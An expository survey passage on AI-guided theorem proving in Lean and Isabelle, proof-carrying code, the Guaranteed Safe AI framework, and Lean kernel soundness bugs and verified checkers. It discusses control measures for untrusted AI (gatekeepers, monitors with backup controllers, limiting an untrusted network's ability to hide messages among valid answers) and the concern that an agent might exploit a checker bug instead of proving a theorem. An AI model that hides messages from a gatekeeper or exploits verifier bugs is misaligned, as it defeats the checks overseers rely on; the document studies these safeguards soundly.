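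Search with tactics produces an AND/OR tree. A goal is an OR node, because one successful tactic is enough to prove it. A tactic that leaves several subgoals creates an AND node, because every subgoal needs a proof. Backward search in LK has the same structure, because the prover chooses a rule at each sequent and must then prove every premise of that rule.

Subgoals that share metavariables are harder to separate, as in connection tableaux. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates subgoals only when they contain no unassigned metavariables, and otherwise treats them as a single state.

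### Tree search with a language model

Reap runs Monte Carlo tree search inside Lean, guided by Reaper-1, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. For each goal, Reaper-1 receives the hypotheses, the conclusion and eight possibly relevant library theorems chosen by another model. It then proposes six tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. At an AND node, where every subgoal must be proved, Reap uses the estimate for the hardest unsolved subgoal. It works on the harder subgoals first because failing to prove one makes work on the others useless.

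Reaper-1 learned tactics from existing Lean proofs, then had five stages of reinforcement learning on about 25,000 competition problems. In each stage, Reap searched for proofs and trained the model on the ones Lean accepted. Wang and colleagues tested three versions on miniF2F, a collection of 244 competition-style problems in Lean, with 32 attempts per problem. The proof lengths, tree sizes and tactic lengths below cover only the 151 problems that all three versions solved.

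| | Before reinforcement learning | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 152 (62.3%) | 191 (78.3%) | 195 (79.9%) |
| Mean tactics per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Mean nodes per search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Median characters per tactic | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Tactics tried in Lean (millions) | 24.57 | 18.01 | 5.99 |
| Total running time of tactics (hours) | 699 | 1,067 | 805 |

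Training made the search trees about twenty times smaller but did not reduce the total work, because the model learned to combine several operations into one long tactic, which Lean takes longer to run. The training method encourages this by counting every tactic as one step, however much it does. The final model also needed little search, and still solved 188 problems with one-sixteenth of the usual search budget. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, some larger models that write whole proofs at once do better with 32 attempts. Pythagoras-Prover, for example, has 4 billion parameters and solves 86.1%.

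Tactics can also turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, since many are not invertible. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effort wasted on such goals by running two counterexample finders, Nitpick and QuickCheck, on each new goal in Isabelle and discarding the goals they refute. The system also repairs rejected tactics and calls Sledgehammer if the tree search fails. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark from seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked correctness proof. Earlier language models trained on seL4 proofs had proved fewer than 10% of them.

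### Lemmas as cuts

A Lean user can state a lemma in the middle of a proof with `have h : A`. If the goal is Γ ⇒ C, this leaves two subgoals:

1. Γ ⇒ A
2. Γ, A ⇒ C

This is the cut rule applied backward, with one formula on the right. A language model can suggest a few plausible formulas for A instead of trying every one. These can include formulas that no cut-free search could reach, such as the lemma J in the short proof of I(T(n)).

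A lemma can help the search even if the proof uses it only once. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics in a row and the model proposes six at each step. An exhaustive search may have to try 6¹⁰ sequences, or about 60 million. If a lemma divides the proof into two parts of five tactics each, the search has to try at most 2 × 6⁵ = 15,552. If the original goal is provable, it is still provable with the lemma as an extra assumption, by weakening. But the lemma itself may be false or harder to prove than the goal.

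Reaper-1 used more lemmas as training went on. Between stages 4 and 5, the share of its tactics that mainly introduce an intermediate claim or something similar rose from 15.9% to 35.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at finding useful intermediate results. However, stage 5 added only four solved problems. The much larger gain before stage 4 came with more use of automated solvers and case splits.

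Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, make lemmas the basic unit of the search. A language model either proves a goal directly or writes a Lean proof that relies on unproved lemmas, which become the new goals. Lean checks that the goal really follows from them. LEVER then has to decide whether to continue with these lemmas or ask for a different set, and it does so by estimating the cost V of finishing each part:

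- V(set of lemmas) = the sum of V over the lemmas in the set
- V(goal) = the smallest V among the sets found so far and a fresh attempt.

LEVER ignores money already spent when deciding what to try next. Suppose the estimated costs are $0.15 and $0.20 for the two lemmas in its current plan, and $0.60 for a fresh attempt at the goal. LEVER continues with the lemmas because their total, $0.35, is lower. If the first lemma turns out to be false, its estimated cost becomes infinite, and LEVER makes a fresh attempt.

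Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an agent that keeps the whole proof in one long conversation. Both used the same language model and had a budget of $3 per problem. On 80 problems from PutnamBench, a Lean collection based on the Putnam mathematics competition, LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, and the other agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. These figures assume that both programs could reuse the same share of previously processed text at a discount. Under the actual charges for each run, the other agent solved 86.3% and LEVER was 16% cheaper.

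The choice of problems limits how far the result generalizes. Jain and colleagues selected problems based on how much the other agent had spent solving them in an earlier run, and left out the easiest and the hardest. They attribute the savings to shorter conversations. LEVER works on each lemma separately, and it read less than half as much text as the other agent. The other agent could also state lemmas, so the comparison measures the benefit of proving lemmas separately, not the benefit of having them.

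## Why proofs have been proposed as a check on learned systems

Lean can take suggestions from an unreliable language model because its kernel checks every finished proof. Researchers have proposed the same arrangement for programs, plans and other things that learned systems produce. The argument runs as follows:

1. A learned system can give a wrong answer that reads just as well as a right one.
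2. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes time roughly proportional to its length.
3. The program that checks proofs can be small enough for people to read and understand.
4. So if an answer comes with a proof that it is correct, and the proof passes the check, we can accept the answer without trusting or understanding the system that produced it.

Two arguments about the library illustrate the first premise. "Every book on loan has a due date, and this book is on loan, so it has a due date" is valid. "Every book on loan has a due date, and this book has a due date, so it is on loan" is equally fluent but invalid. A proof checker rejects the second argument because no rule permits its last step.

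*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains the second premise by treating a proof as a string of symbols. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so a search has an enormous number of candidates, while a checker reads only one. The paper's example of a checker is a 300-line Python program that runs in linear time and checks proofs in Metamath, a formal system that can express all of standard mathematics.

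The premise does not guarantee that the proof is short. A cut-free proof of Boolos's inference, for example, is too long for even the fastest checker. The conclusion also depends on the checker having no bugs and on the formal statement meaning what people take it to mean. Later sections examine both assumptions.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee worked out this arrangement for ordinary programs in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. Some programs run much faster if an operating system lets them work directly in its own memory, but a faulty or malicious one could then do serious damage. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, divide the work between a producer, who supplies the program, and a consumer, which runs it:

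1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do and what it may assume when it starts.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The consumer computes from the program the statement that needs a proof, and checks that the enclosed proof establishes it.
4. If the proof passes, the consumer can run the program any number of times without further checks.

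Their main example is a table in the operating system's memory. Each entry has a tag at some address a and a data word at address a+8. A program may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Write T for "the tag is not zero". The policy then lets the program assume Read(a), Read(a+8) and T→Write(a+8). In slightly simplified form, the producer's program is:

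1. Load the data word.
2. Load the tag.
3. Add 1 to the loaded data.
4. If the tag is zero, stop.
5. Store the result in the data word.

The consumer works backward from the end of the program and adds a condition for each use of memory. Step 5 requires Write(a+8). The program reaches step 5 only if the tag is not zero, so step 4 turns this condition into T→Write(a+8). Steps 2 and 1 add Read(a) and Read(a+8). The producer therefore has to prove this sequent:

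Read(a), Read(a+8), T→Write(a+8) ⇒ Read(a+8) ∧ Read(a) ∧ (T→Write(a+8)).

Applying the right rule for ∧ twice reduces the sequent to axioms, apart from weakening. (The original program reads the tag from address (a+8)−8, so its proof also needs a little arithmetic.) Without step 4, the right side would contain Write(a+8) on its own. That sequent is false under an interpretation in which the tag is zero and the data is read-only, so it has no proof and the consumer rejects the program.

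An attacker who changes the program on its way to the consumer will usually change the statement that needs a proof, and the enclosed proof will no longer prove it. If the altered program still passes the check, it obeys the policy, so the consumer is safe.

Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, small programs that select the network traffic an application receives. Their theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The checker was about five pages long and took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds to check a proof. The filters ran about ten times faster than filters in the standard interpreted language, which have every memory access tested as it happens. After 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on their network, one filter had saved as much time as checking its proof had taken.

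Programs with loops are harder, because the proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) identifies finding invariants as the main difficulty for general programs. Like a lemma, an invariant may take ingenuity to find, but the consumer doesn't have to trust it, since the proof must show that it holds. Necula searched for proofs in a sequent-style calculus, because a simple backward search with the rules of natural deduction would never end. A second program then translated the proofs into natural deduction for the checker. Checking proofs in the full proof language can take exponential time, so Necula had to restrict the language. The second premise therefore depends on the proof format.

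Linux uses a different method for eBPF, its system for running small programs inside the operating system. A verifier in the operating system analyses each program, and the producer sends no proof. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this verifier rejects some safe programs.

### Letting AI write the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to powerful AI. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the knowledge and algorithms, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. AI would do most of this work, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. AI would not write the proof checker. Computer chips, laboratory machines and drones would run only code with a valid proof.

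Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to help discover algorithms, but they expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, an AI system would either write ordinary code directly or extract an algorithm from a trained network by mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside such networks. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI system may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

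They also argue that only proof will be enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every interpretation satisfying the axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. But the proof may be missing only because the axioms leave something out. For example, we can't prove that a vault stays shut without assumptions about the strength of its steel, however strong the vault is. Even if the axioms describe every state of a computer, the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and it may be far too long to find.

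### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, present a more general framework. The authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. The framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

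In the simplest case, the verifier proves a sequent of the form

world model, output ⇒ specification.

Suppose an AI system translates a program from C into Rust. The specification could require the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model would describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, the world model would also have to cover other drivers, pedestrians and the weather.

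Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to randomly varied ones |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures; level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
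| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a bound on how much a search of finite length has left uncovered |
| 9 | An upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a formal proof |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees. They think level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

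### Harms that are hard to specify

Many harms have no formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in normal conditions but fail once a system optimizes for it.

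In reply, they point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They add that some useful specifications are fairly simple, such as a requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, another co-author, argues that a specification need not capture everything people value, because it can rule out certain states of a particular system. This suits electrical grids and supply chains, but Ammann agrees that it doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

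The critics include Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. This is a good objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI, but not to using proofs in the narrow domains.

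### World models that may be wrong

Even a flawless proof about a model of the world can fail to establish anything about the world if the model is wrong. The critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models of the most serious threats. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order could make a dangerous virus. Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such modelling is far beyond the state of the art, since biologists don't know what much of human DNA and RNA does.

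Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, a model might imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with the cell's surface proteins. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, so a gene for a poison would need a separate rule. Hatfield-Dodds finds it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone could build one for human psychology.

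Omohundro avoids the biological question in his own comment by proposing that a biosafety board list the permitted DNA sequences. The proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is much easier to prove, but the board alone would have to judge which sequences are safe.

The framework also allows for uncertainty and, as Martinez Suñe points out in a reply to Dickson, does not depend on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues show how an error rate in the world model would weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and we prove that a plan of n steps is safe according to the model. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

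One way to deal with this is to verify only a short period at a time. Ammann describes a design in which a capable but untrusted controller runs a system for as long as a simpler backup could still return it to safety. The verifier then needs to look only a few steps ahead. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. However, the guarantee holds only if the model is right, which is what the monitor tests. Monitoring still can't prevent an accident that is itself the first sign of an error.

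In proof-carrying code, the consumer computes the statement to be proved from the same program it is about to run. The buyer of a DNA machine cannot do this, because the physical machine may differ from the design in the proof. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but the buyer would still have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### Checking an answer and verifying a network

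Proving that a large neural network always behaves well may be infeasible, even with a good specification and world model. Hatfield-Dodds calls the numbers inside such networks "completely intractable to reason about", and Ammann largely agrees. But Ammann's approach does not require proofs about large networks, because it can check their outputs instead.

Suppose a network factorizes 8,051 as 83 × 97. We can check this with one multiplication, without knowing anything about the network. To show that the network factorizes every number correctly, we would have to reason about the network itself. More generally, let f(x) be the network's answer to question x, and let C(x, y) mean that y is a correct answer to x. Checking one answer means proving C(a, f(a)) for a particular a, while verifying the network means proving ∀x C(x, f(x)).

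Omohundro proposes to put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network must supply a proof that each answer meets the specification, and the gatekeeper releases the answer only if the proof is valid. The system may release no answer at all, but it never releases one that violates the specification, and we can prove this by reasoning about the gatekeeper alone.

Even with a valid proof, if many answers meet the specification, an untrustworthy network could choose among them to pass on a hidden message or serve some other purpose. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The network can then only give that answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, so Ammann also considers limiting how much choice the network has instead.

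The British research agency ARIA funded work on a gatekeeper based on scientific world models and proofs. In November 2025, ARIA said it had abandoned the selection process for the machine-learning part of the programme. The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* moves £18 million from training models to building tools for mathematical assurance, which are meant to help large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work. The agency also decided to focus on making society more resilient, because timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA expects to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can often write down both the design and the requirements. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

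### An incompleteness argument

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that every fixed verifier must miss some safe behaviour, however much computing power it has. The argument uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while most strings of a million random digits can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

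Let x encode one case, consisting of an input, the AI system's output and a policy, and let P(x) mean that the output obeys the policy. A verifier is a fixed formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. Hasan's theorem states that, once n is large enough, the theory cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the theory proves such statements for arbitrarily large n.
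2. For any such n, write a program that lists the theory's proofs until it finds one of a statement "P(x) and K(x) > n", and then outputs x.
3. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n. Writing n takes only about log n digits, or 20 binary digits when n is a million.
4. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n, so K(x) is less than n.
5. But the theory proves only true statements, so K(x) is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

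Hasan also assumes that a fixed share of all encoded cases comply with their policies, which implies that compliant cases can be arbitrarily complex. Hasan concludes from this and the theorem that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, and recommends attaching a proof to each case instead.

Neither conclusion follows. The theorem rules out proofs that a case is both compliant and complex. The obstacle is proving complexity, since Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the same argument works without P. A verifier may still be able to prove P(x) without proving that x is complex. For example, about half of all outputs obey the policy "the output begins with 0", including extremely complex ones, and a checker can confirm each case by reading one digit. Every fixed verifier does fail on some policies, such as "this program never halts", but that is because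 no procedure can decide them.

Attaching proofs doesn't avoid the limit either, because the consumer still checks them in a fixed theory, and the producer can't attach a proof of P(x) if that theory has none. A better reason for attaching proofs to single cases is that the producer does the searching. The consumer doesn't have to recognize every safe program and can reject any that arrives without a valid proof. If a safe program has no known proof, the producer can change the program to make it easier to prove safe. Necula and Lee suggest adding run-time checks, which slow the program somewhat.

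## The programs that check proofs

A proof assistant is a large program, and any part of it may contain bugs. Its designers therefore rely on a small part, the kernel, for the final check of every proof. There are two classic designs. In the LCF design, only the kernel can create theorems. In the design associated with the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, the assistant outputs a complete proof for a separate program to check.

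One step in the proof about library books helps to compare the programs that check proofs. It derives D(a) from L(a) and the library's rule R, which is ∀x (L(x)→D(x)).

### A protected type of theorems

Robin Milner and colleagues built the proof assistant LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) in the 1970s. Milner designed the programming language ML to support such programs (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). ML lets a programmer define a type of data and fix the only functions that may create it, and rejects code that tries to create it any other way. LCF defined theorems as such a type, with the inference rules as the only functions that could create them.

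The assistants HOL and Isabelle follow the same design. Their theorems are sequents with one formula on the right, and their rules resemble natural deduction:

1. assume(R) returns R ⇒ R.
2. specialize(a, theorem 1) returns R ⇒ L(a)→D(a).
3. assume(L(a)) returns L(a) ⇒ L(a).
4. modus_ponens(theorem 2, theorem 3) returns R, L(a) ⇒ D(a).

The last function first checks that theorem 2 is an implication and that theorem 3 proves the implication's first half. A tactic can be thousands of lines long and full of mistakes, but it can produce a theorem only by calling these functions. The program can discard each step after taking it, which saves memory, but then anyone who doubts the result has to run the same kernel again.

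### Complete proof objects

De Bruijn's Automath project, which began in 1967, stored each proof as an object that a program could check in full. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces such objects and a small, independent program can check them. Anyone who doubts a proof can then check it with a different program, written by somebody else in another language. However, a complete proof can take up a great deal of space.

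Lean uses this design. Its kernel does not check LK derivations, though. It checks terms of a type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. For example, a proof of A→B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The terms correspond to natural deduction:

| Natural deduction | Proof term |
|---|---|
| Assume A, derive B, conclude A→B | `fun h => t`, where t is the proof of B |
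| From A→B and A, conclude B | `f h`, the function f applied to h |
| Prove A(x) for arbitrary x, conclude ∀x A(x) | `fun x => t` |
| From ∀x A(x), conclude A(a) | `f a` |
| From A and B, conclude A∧B | `⟨s, t⟩`, a pair of proofs |

If r is a proof of R and h is a proof of L(a), the library step is the term `r a h`. The kernel checks this proof by checking that the types match. The term `r a` has type L(a)→D(a) and `h` has type L(a), so `r a h` has type D(a), which is the statement to be proved.

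We can also translate LJ proofs into terms. The assumptions on the left of a sequent become variables, a right rule builds a function or a pair, and the left rule for → applies a function. A cut substitutes the lemma's proof wherever the proof of the goal uses the lemma. Sequent proofs that differ only in the order of independent steps usually become the same term. LK's extra formulas on the right have no direct counterpart in these terms, so classical proofs use the excluded middle, which Lean derives from an axiom of choice.

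Lean's kernel also evaluates expressions, so it can accept 2+2=4 by computing both sides, and it processes definitions of new data types such as lists and trees. These features make it much more complicated than a checker for LK. Its logic is also strong. Earlier work had shown that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's type theory and this extended set theory also prove the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

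### Evidence that guides a focused checker

A de Bruijn-style checker needs every detail of a proof, but provers differ in which details they record. A resolution prover lists clauses, a tableau prover records a tree, and some programs record only which assumptions they used. Dale Miller and colleagues developed foundational proof certificates to check proofs in all these formats with one kernel based on the focused calculus LKF.

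The kernel builds an LKF proof and consults the prover's evidence wherever there is something to choose. A short logic program for each kind of evidence translates it into answers. For the library step, R appears on the right in negated form, as ∃x (L(x) ∧⁺ ¬D(x)). Let L be positive and D negative. The store contains this formula, ¬L(a) and the goal D(a), and the check goes as follows:

1. The kernel needs a formula to focus on, and the evidence selects the existential one.
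2. The kernel needs a term for x, and the evidence supplies a.
3. The rule for ∧⁺ creates two branches. L(a) closes against ¬L(a), and ¬D(a) closes against D(a).

If the evidence supplied the term b instead of a, the branch for L(b) would fail. If it supplied no term, the kernel could insert a metavariable and use unification to find a. Bad evidence can make the kernel fail or search forever, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid formula, because every step it accepts is an LKF step. If we delete the evidence from a successful check, an ordinary LKF proof remains.

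For a resolution proof, the certificate can supply each derived clause as a lemma. The kernel cuts on the clause and finds a short proof that it follows from its two parents. The certificate can therefore be brief, but the kernel has to repeat some of the prover's work.

### Passing sequent proofs to Lisa

Translating proofs directly between every pair of n systems requires n(n−1) translators, counting each direction separately. With a common format, each system needs only one program to write it and one to read it, or 2n programs in total. *SC-TPTP* (Cailler and Guilloud, 2024) proposes sequent proofs as the common format for first-order logic, especially for tableau provers, whose steps are already close to sequent rules.

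The format extends the one that provers already use for the TPTP library. Each line gives a sequent, the rule that produced it, the rule's parameters and the premises. The library step uses the left rule for ∀, and its line contains the following:

| Part of the line | Content |
|---|---|
| Sequent | ∀x (L(x)→D(x)), L(a) ⇒ D(a) |
| Rule | leftAll |
| Parameters | the position of the quantified formula on the left, and the term a |
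| Premise | L(a)→D(a), L(a) ⇒ D(a) |

A program checks the line by finding the quantified formula, replacing x with a, and comparing the result with the premise. It doesn't need unification, because the prover has already recorded the term to substitute.

Cailler and Guilloud connected the tableau prover Goéland to Lisa, a proof assistant based on sequent calculus. A Lisa user can call Goéland like a tactic. Goéland searches for a proof and writes it in the SC-TPTP format, and Lisa imports it as a proof of its own. Another program exports the proofs to Coq. SC-TPTP also allows larger steps, such as a chain of reasoning with equations, but ideally each comes with a procedure for expanding it into basic steps.

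Provers usually omit or compress steps and leave out the terms they chose, as Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen (2026) point out in *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic*. They extended the prover Leo-III to write detailed proofs for an independent checker. Their prototype reconstructs about 80% of the steps automatically, and the work exposed several bugs in Leo-III.

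### Certificates for SMT solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a formula can be true when some of its symbols have fixed meanings, such as "+" for addition. It combines a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic, equality and other theories. Program verifiers rely heavily on SMT solvers. For example, Verus, a verifier for Rust, uses the solver Z3 to check whether a program can violate its specification. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, Verus accepts the program.

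A solver that answers "satisfiable" can supply an interpretation that anyone can check, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" can't be checked without a proof. When a solver is used to verify a program, a wrong "unsatisfiable" makes a faulty program look safe. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) notes that researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in the solver Z3.

A certificate lists the steps that lead to the contradiction. Philipp illustrates the propositional part with four clauses, which the certificate refutes in two steps:

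1. x∨y
2. x∨¬y
3. ¬x∨y
4. ¬x∨¬y
5. x  (hint: 1, 2)
6. the empty clause  (hint: 5, 3, 4)

To check line 5, the checker sets x to false. Line 1 then makes y true, which makes line 2 false. For line 6, line 5 makes x true, line 3 makes y true, and line 4 is then false. The hints list the clauses in the order the checker uses them, so the checker never has to search for them.

Steps that involve arithmetic or equality need other justifications. Suppose the assumptions are x ≥ y+1 and y ≥ x. The certificate can give the multipliers 1 and 1. The checker multiplies the inequalities by them and adds the results to get the contradiction 0 ≥ 1. This check takes only simple arithmetic, even when the multipliers are hard to find.

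Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, extend Z3 to write such certificates and build verified checkers for them. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The agents wrote one checker in Isabelle and proved it sound there. They wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus. Verus relies on Z3, so the agents also collected Z3's answers about the checkers and had them certified. The soundness of the Isabelle checker does not depend on Verus, so this certification is not circular.

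In November 2026 Philipp reported that the system had certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages:

| Source of the queries | Queries |
|---|---|
| Checker for answer set programming | 1,944 |
| SMT checker | 1,394 |
| Checker for propositional certificates | 195 |
| 17 example packages | 193 |

Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the queries, and a separate Isabelle-verified program certified the other 16, which involve operations on individual bits. Certification took about as long as Verus took to verify the packages. But 95% of the queries come from the project's own checkers, and the example packages were also its own. Philipp states that the result does not estimate coverage for arbitrary code.

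The agents' own tests were not enough. In tests with planted errors, a version of the Rust checker that printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate still passed verification, because the specification did not cover the printed message. The agents also wrote a program to check the last stage of Verus's translation into queries. It reported complete success in every round of testing, but four of six independent reviews of the underlying definitions found serious errors. In one case, two parsers read a specially made symbol differently, so the system certified a false claim. Philipp fixed these faults. The project still relies on the correctness of Isabelle's kernel, several compilers and parsers, the earlier stages of Verus's translation, and the specifications.

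### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean's kernel had soundness bugs in 2026. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains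 that the kernel had failed to check part of certain data type definitions. The developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

Lean's main independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof, but because of a different bug. Its developer had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar had used an older version. The proof had to exploit both bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its code for data types was a translation of the kernel's code. A second checker therefore adds less protection if its author copied code from the first.

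Machine Logic drew a harsher conclusion, comparing proof objects to a spare car that one tows everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either. It reported no known case of an independent checker catching a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. It also blamed the bug on the design, since systems with proof objects tend to put too much into the kernel. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This supports using several checkers, although the evidence comes from a deliberate search for bugs, not from false proofs that anyone had relied on.

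De Moura also rejected a proposal to restrict the user-written code that builds proofs in Lean. An attacker could bypass such a restriction by editing the stored proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input on its own.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed that a bug in how Lean extracts part of a text could make it display its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof.

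### A verified checker for Lean

Lean's developers responded by supporting more checkers. By December, a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 of them. But in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) argues that the real solution is a checker proved never to accept a false statement. AI had become good at finding bugs, and people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked.

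Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. It handled a sizeable part of mathlib but was too slow, because it had to produce a second proof alongside every proof it checked. A verified checker doesn't have to produce these second proofs, because one general proof covers everything it accepts.

The result was con-leche, which Claude models wrote and proved correct under Breitner's close supervision. The proof resembles the soundness proof for LK. It interprets each Lean type as a set and each term as a member of its type's set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so it can have no proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

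The verification rules out mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but users still have to trust several things:

- The set theory behind the proof must be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof has to assume this.
- The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. Other checkers can check that proof too.
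- The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, and the library code it runs with, may have bugs. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

Since October, Lean has come with the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four on a project, along with the official kernel. No checker can verify that a theorem means what its author claims.

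### Validating a proof from an untrusted author

Lean's manual treats every AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks:

1. Look for the blue double check marks beside the theorem. They mean that the kernel has accepted the proof, provided that everything it imports is sound.
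2. Run `#print axioms`. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, and a gap in an earlier lemma does not remove the check marks. This command lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including the special axiom that stands for a gap. Only three standard axioms should appear: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.
3. Run `lean4checker --fresh`, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches code that added a theorem without a proper check.
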